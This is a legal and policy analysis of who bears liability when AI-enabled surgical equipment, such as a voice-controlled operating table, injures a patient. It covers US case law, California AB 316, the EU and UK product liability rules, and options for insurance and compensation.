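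A case about the da Vinci robot tested whether warning the surgeon is enough. In 2008, a surgeon at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State used the robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised robotic prostate operation. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous lower-abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head-down. Taylor had an index of 39 and had undergone three such surgeries. Because of his weight, the surgeon did not tilt him steeply. Taylor suffered a torn rectum and other serious complications, and died about four years later.

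In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, the surgeon and hospital settled, and a jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon about its surgical robot. The Washington Supreme Court overturned that verdict and ordered a new trial. Justice Owens (2017) wrote for the court that the trial judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, Harrison, which had bought the robot. Harrison let surgeons use the robot alone after two supervised operations, while experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident. Owens reasoned that a hospital can't set sensible requirements for its surgeons if it doesn't know the risks, just as an airline needs the aircraft manual even if its pilots have it.

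Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but argued in dissent that Taylor's widow could not sue over a duty owed to the hospital. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the decision an outlier that courts in other states are unlikely to follow. A manufacturer can avoid the dispute at almost no cost by sending every warning to both the surgeons and the hospital.

### California's rule on blaming the AI

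Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. An analysis prepared for the Legislature gives the example of an AI that misdiagnoses a patient, and treats the rule as relevant to both malpractice and product claims. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, labour unions supported the bill, while the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

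The law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. It also applies to anyone who used the AI, including the surgeon. A surgeon could not defend against a claim by saying that the AI lowered the table on its own, but could play the recording of "light down" and argue that the manufacturer's design caused the injury.

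### The EU's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software is a product. The preamble, in the text agreed as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), mentions voice assistants that control other products. Such an assistant counts as part of the product it controls if that product's manufacturer supplies it or consents to its use, but merely making a connection technically possible does not count as consent. A manufacturer that fits a standard network port to an operating table would therefore not automatically be liable for every voice interface that a hospital connects to it.

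A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of other connected products. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt from liability for defects, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is not. A company selling a product like VISA would therefore be liable for defects in its speech recogniser, even if the recogniser's developer gave it away and was exempt.

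The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once a patient has sued and presented a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If necessary, it can also require the evidence to be in an understandable form, which helps when the evidence consists of model settings and millions of log entries. The directive might not have helped someone in the position of Erin Ralph, the TruDi patient who wanted answers before suing, because it leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law.

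The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the injury is typical of the defect, the court presumes the causal link too. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The European Parliament and Council mention innovative medical devices and machine learning as sources of such complexity, and a patient would not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

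If a table drops when a surgeon asks for less light, that might count as an obvious malfunction, although the manufacturer could argue that the table obeyed a valid command. A missing log can also lead to a presumption of defect, but only if the law required the product to keep one. The EU AI Act's logging duty would not cover a voice controller for a Class I table, so the patient might have to argue that the technology is too complex for them to prove the defect.

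A patient has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and the company responsible, but normally no more than ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the AI Act, may have no logs of the operation when a claim arrives.

### Which products and countries it covers

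The new rules cover products that companies first supply or put to use in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day covered by neither the new rules nor the old directive, until a correction in May 2026 changed the date. An interface that was already on sale stays under the old rules, but a software update that substantially modifies it counts as a new launch. Adding table control to a lamp interface in 2027 would probably be such a modification.

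EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The governing coalition then announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the law had passed, and according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), it covers software and AI from 9 December. Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a country puts the directive into national law,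 a patient there generally cannot use it against a private company and may have to rely on the old rules.

National versions of the directive also differ. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland does not allow this defence. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for patients to show that proof is too difficult, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

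The directive does not cover a hospital's negligence. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Someone suing a hospital for poor training or unsafe settings therefore still depends on ordinary national law. The MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this leaves and the case for a new proposal in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing AI liability rules back.

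### The United Kingdom

Great Britain also imposes liability without fault for defective products, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the Act applies to physical products. Voice software built into an operating table would probably count as part of the table, but it is less clear whether the Act covers voice software that runs in the cloud. A patient who could not use the Act would have to prove negligence.

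The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The consultation for its *Product liability* project opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission provisionally proposes that the law cover software and AI systems however companies supply them, and that courts be allowed to presume a defect when a case involves exceptional difficulties of proof. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass legislation for any changes to take effect.

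Northern Ireland has to implement the EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. So a patient in Belfast could soon have a stronger product claim than a patient in Liverpool injured by the same interface.

### Four versions of the "table down" incident

In each version below, the surgeon asks for less light, the table lowers while a camera arm is attached, and the movement tears the patient's tissue. One manufacturer sells the table together with its voice control, which uses a language model from an outside supplier. No court has decided such a case, so the answers are judgements about how the rules would probably apply.

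| What went wrong | Most exposed | Also exposed | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer knew that suction noise could hide the first word | Manufacturer | Hospital, if it ignored a warning | Dated complaints, noise tests, proof of who received warnings |
| The hospital switched off the block on moving the table with an arm attached | Hospital | Manufacturer, if the block was unreliable | Settings log, false-alarm records, instructions for use |
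| The surgeon said "yes" to "Lower the table?" without listening | Surgeon or employer | Manufacturer, if it asked too often | Original audio, number and subject of earlier questions |
| The supplier changed its model, and the new one guesses which device to move | Manufacturer; in the EU, also the supplier | Hospital, if it skipped its own checks | Version records, the same recording played through both versions |

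If the manufacturer had received complaints about the recognition flaw before the operation, they would help the patient show that it should have fixed the flaw or warned people about it. Some American states also allow punitive damages for knowingly ignoring a danger. The manufacturer might point to the manual's instruction that surgeons pause the suction before speaking. In the United States, that could defeat a claim about warnings but not necessarily a claim about the design. In the EU, the instruction would not make a defective table safe, and after the complaints the manufacturer could hardly argue that the flaw was impossible to discover. If the hospital had received the same warning and never told its theatre staff, it could be negligent too.

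Suppose a faulty sensor kept stopping the operating table from moving when no robotic arm was attached, and staff turned off the safeguard to get through the day's operations. The hospital would have to explain why nobody assessed the risk of turning it off or stopped using voice control instead. The false alarms would also weaken the manufacturer's position, because people predictably switch off a safeguard that keeps getting in their way.

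Who pays depends on the legal system. An American jury can often divide fault by percentage, or decide that the hospital's action was the real cause. Under the EU directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient if the product was also defective. The patient could recover everything from the manufacturer, which could then seek a share from the hospital under national law. A hospital that substantially modifies a product and puts it back into service can also count as a manufacturer. Using an off switch the manufacturer provided probably would not count as a substantial modification, but rewiring the sensor might.

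When a surgeon appears to have confirmed a harmful command without paying attention to the question, investigators first need the original audio. A transcribed "yes" is weak evidence because speech recognisers sometimes produce the word when nobody has spoken. If the surgeon did say it, the earlier questions matter, because an interface that had already asked 29 questions about harmless lamp changes made an automatic "yes" likely. Under the EU directive, foreseeable use can include mistakes caused by a lack of concentration, so the design might still be defective. If this was the only question of the day, the surgeon's mistake is harder to excuse.

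In *Taylor*, the court let the jury consider whether the surgeon's disregard of specific warnings was a separate cause that relieved the manufacturer of liability. An American manufacturer could make the same argument here. Professional discipline is less likely, because one distracted answer is weak evidence that a surgeon is unfit to practise. A record of approving dangerous movements without listening would be stronger evidence.

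Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that a product was safe when they sold it. The EU directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including updates. If a supplier's model update causes harm, the supplier can also be liable, unless it proves that the defect came from the manufacturer's design or instructions, such as telling the model always to choose the most likely device without asking. In the United States, the patient could face a longer argument about whether a cloud-based model is a product.

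The best evidence would come from running the before-and-after comparison described earlier on the recording of the incident. If the supplier has deleted the old model, nobody can run that test. The patient could argue that proof had become excessively difficult, but would still have to show that a defect was likely. A hospital that had a contractual right to test updates but didn't use it would also have to explain why.

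### Do clinicians take the blame for systems they cannot control?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that blame for accidents involving automation tends to fall on the nearest human operator, and that this protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

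Lawton and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could be reduced to checking an AI's recommendations while remaining legally responsible for the results, without enough understanding of the system or practical control over it. A clinician could face a claim for following bad advice or for wrongly rejecting good advice.

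The argument is even stronger for some voice-control errors. A doctor can read a recommendation before acting on it, but in the versions with the known flaw and the updated model, the surgeon gave a correct order and had nothing to check before the table moved. Holding the surgeon liable would not have prevented the injury, and it would reduce the pressure on the manufacturer to fix the design. It could also discourage staff from reporting errors, since whoever reports one may be blamed for it.

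Still, there are good reasons to keep surgeons responsible. The patient is unconscious and has trusted the surgeon to decide how to operate. The surgeon can refuse to use voice control in a noisy room or insist that someone else move the table by hand. If surgeons carried no responsibility for their equipment, they would have less reason to learn its limits or to object when a hospital buys a bad product. In the *Taylor* case, the surgeon did not follow the robot manufacturer's specific advice about patient selection and positioning.

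Each argument is right about some decisions. A surgeon should answer for using the interface in conditions they know to be unsuitable, and for approving a clear and rare warning without listening. They should not answer for how a model interprets a garbled word, or for an update that nobody told them about. The practical test is whether the surgeon had the information, the time and a working control. Under this test, a manufacturer cannot transfer responsibility simply by writing "the surgeon must supervise the system at all times" in the manual.

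### Sharing the loss

A hospital and its suppliers can agree in advance who will bear the cost of a claim through an indemnity, in which one party promises to reimburse the other for certain losses. For a voice-controlled operating table, the hospital might ask the manufacturer to cover injuries caused by misinterpreted commands and unannounced updates, while accepting the cost of injuries caused by its own settings and training. The contract should guarantee access to logs and old software versions, because the hospital will struggle to collect for a misinterpreted command if it can't prove that the table misinterpreted it.

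Under the EU directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient, though businesses can still divide the cost between themselves. A manufacturer can also agree not to recover the cost of a defective component from a small software supplier. This protects small companies from ruin, but it leaves the manufacturer paying for a defect it may not have been able to detect. An indemnity is also limited by its cap and by the company's ability to pay. If a start-up caps its indemnity at $1 million and the patient wins $5 million from the hospital, the hospital must pay the other $4 million.

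Insurance spreads rare, expensive losses across many policyholders, but the insurer needs a realistic estimate of the risk. In the invented safety case for the voice-controlled table, a hospital expected at most one unintended movement every ten years. If one in 50 of these movements causes an injury that costs $1 million, the expected loss is at most $2,000 a year. But if the table makes five unintended movements a year because people still have a foot on the pedal, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. An insurer that relied on the hospital's estimate would then charge far too little, while an insurer that distrusted all AI products might refuse to cover a safe product.

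A hospital also needs to check for gaps between its insurance policies. A malpractice insurer might call the incident a product failure, while a technology insurer might exclude bodily injury. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product, cyber and technology policies together, given the new EU rules. In England, NHS patients usually claim against the hospital trust rather than the surgeon, and a state-run scheme covers the trust. This spares surgeons from paying compensation, but they may still be disciplined or feel that they have harmed someone.

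No-fault compensation would help patients most when the cause is hard to establish. New Zealand compensates people for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of negligence, and in return largely bars them from suing for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance covers injuries from faulty medical equipment and from its incorrect use. A patient hurt by the table would therefore not have to prove whether the software or a staff member was to blame, but would still have to show that the table's movement caused the injury. The EU directive allows such schemes.

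The main objection to compensating patients from a public fund is that manufacturers then have less reason to fix dangerous products. Payments may also be lower than a court would award, and once the fund settles a claim, there may be no investigation. A fund can reduce these problems by paying the patient first, requiring the hospital and manufacturer to hand over their logs, and then recovering the money from whoever was at fault. Someone still has to work out what went wrong, but the patient doesn't have to wait for the answer or pay for the experts.
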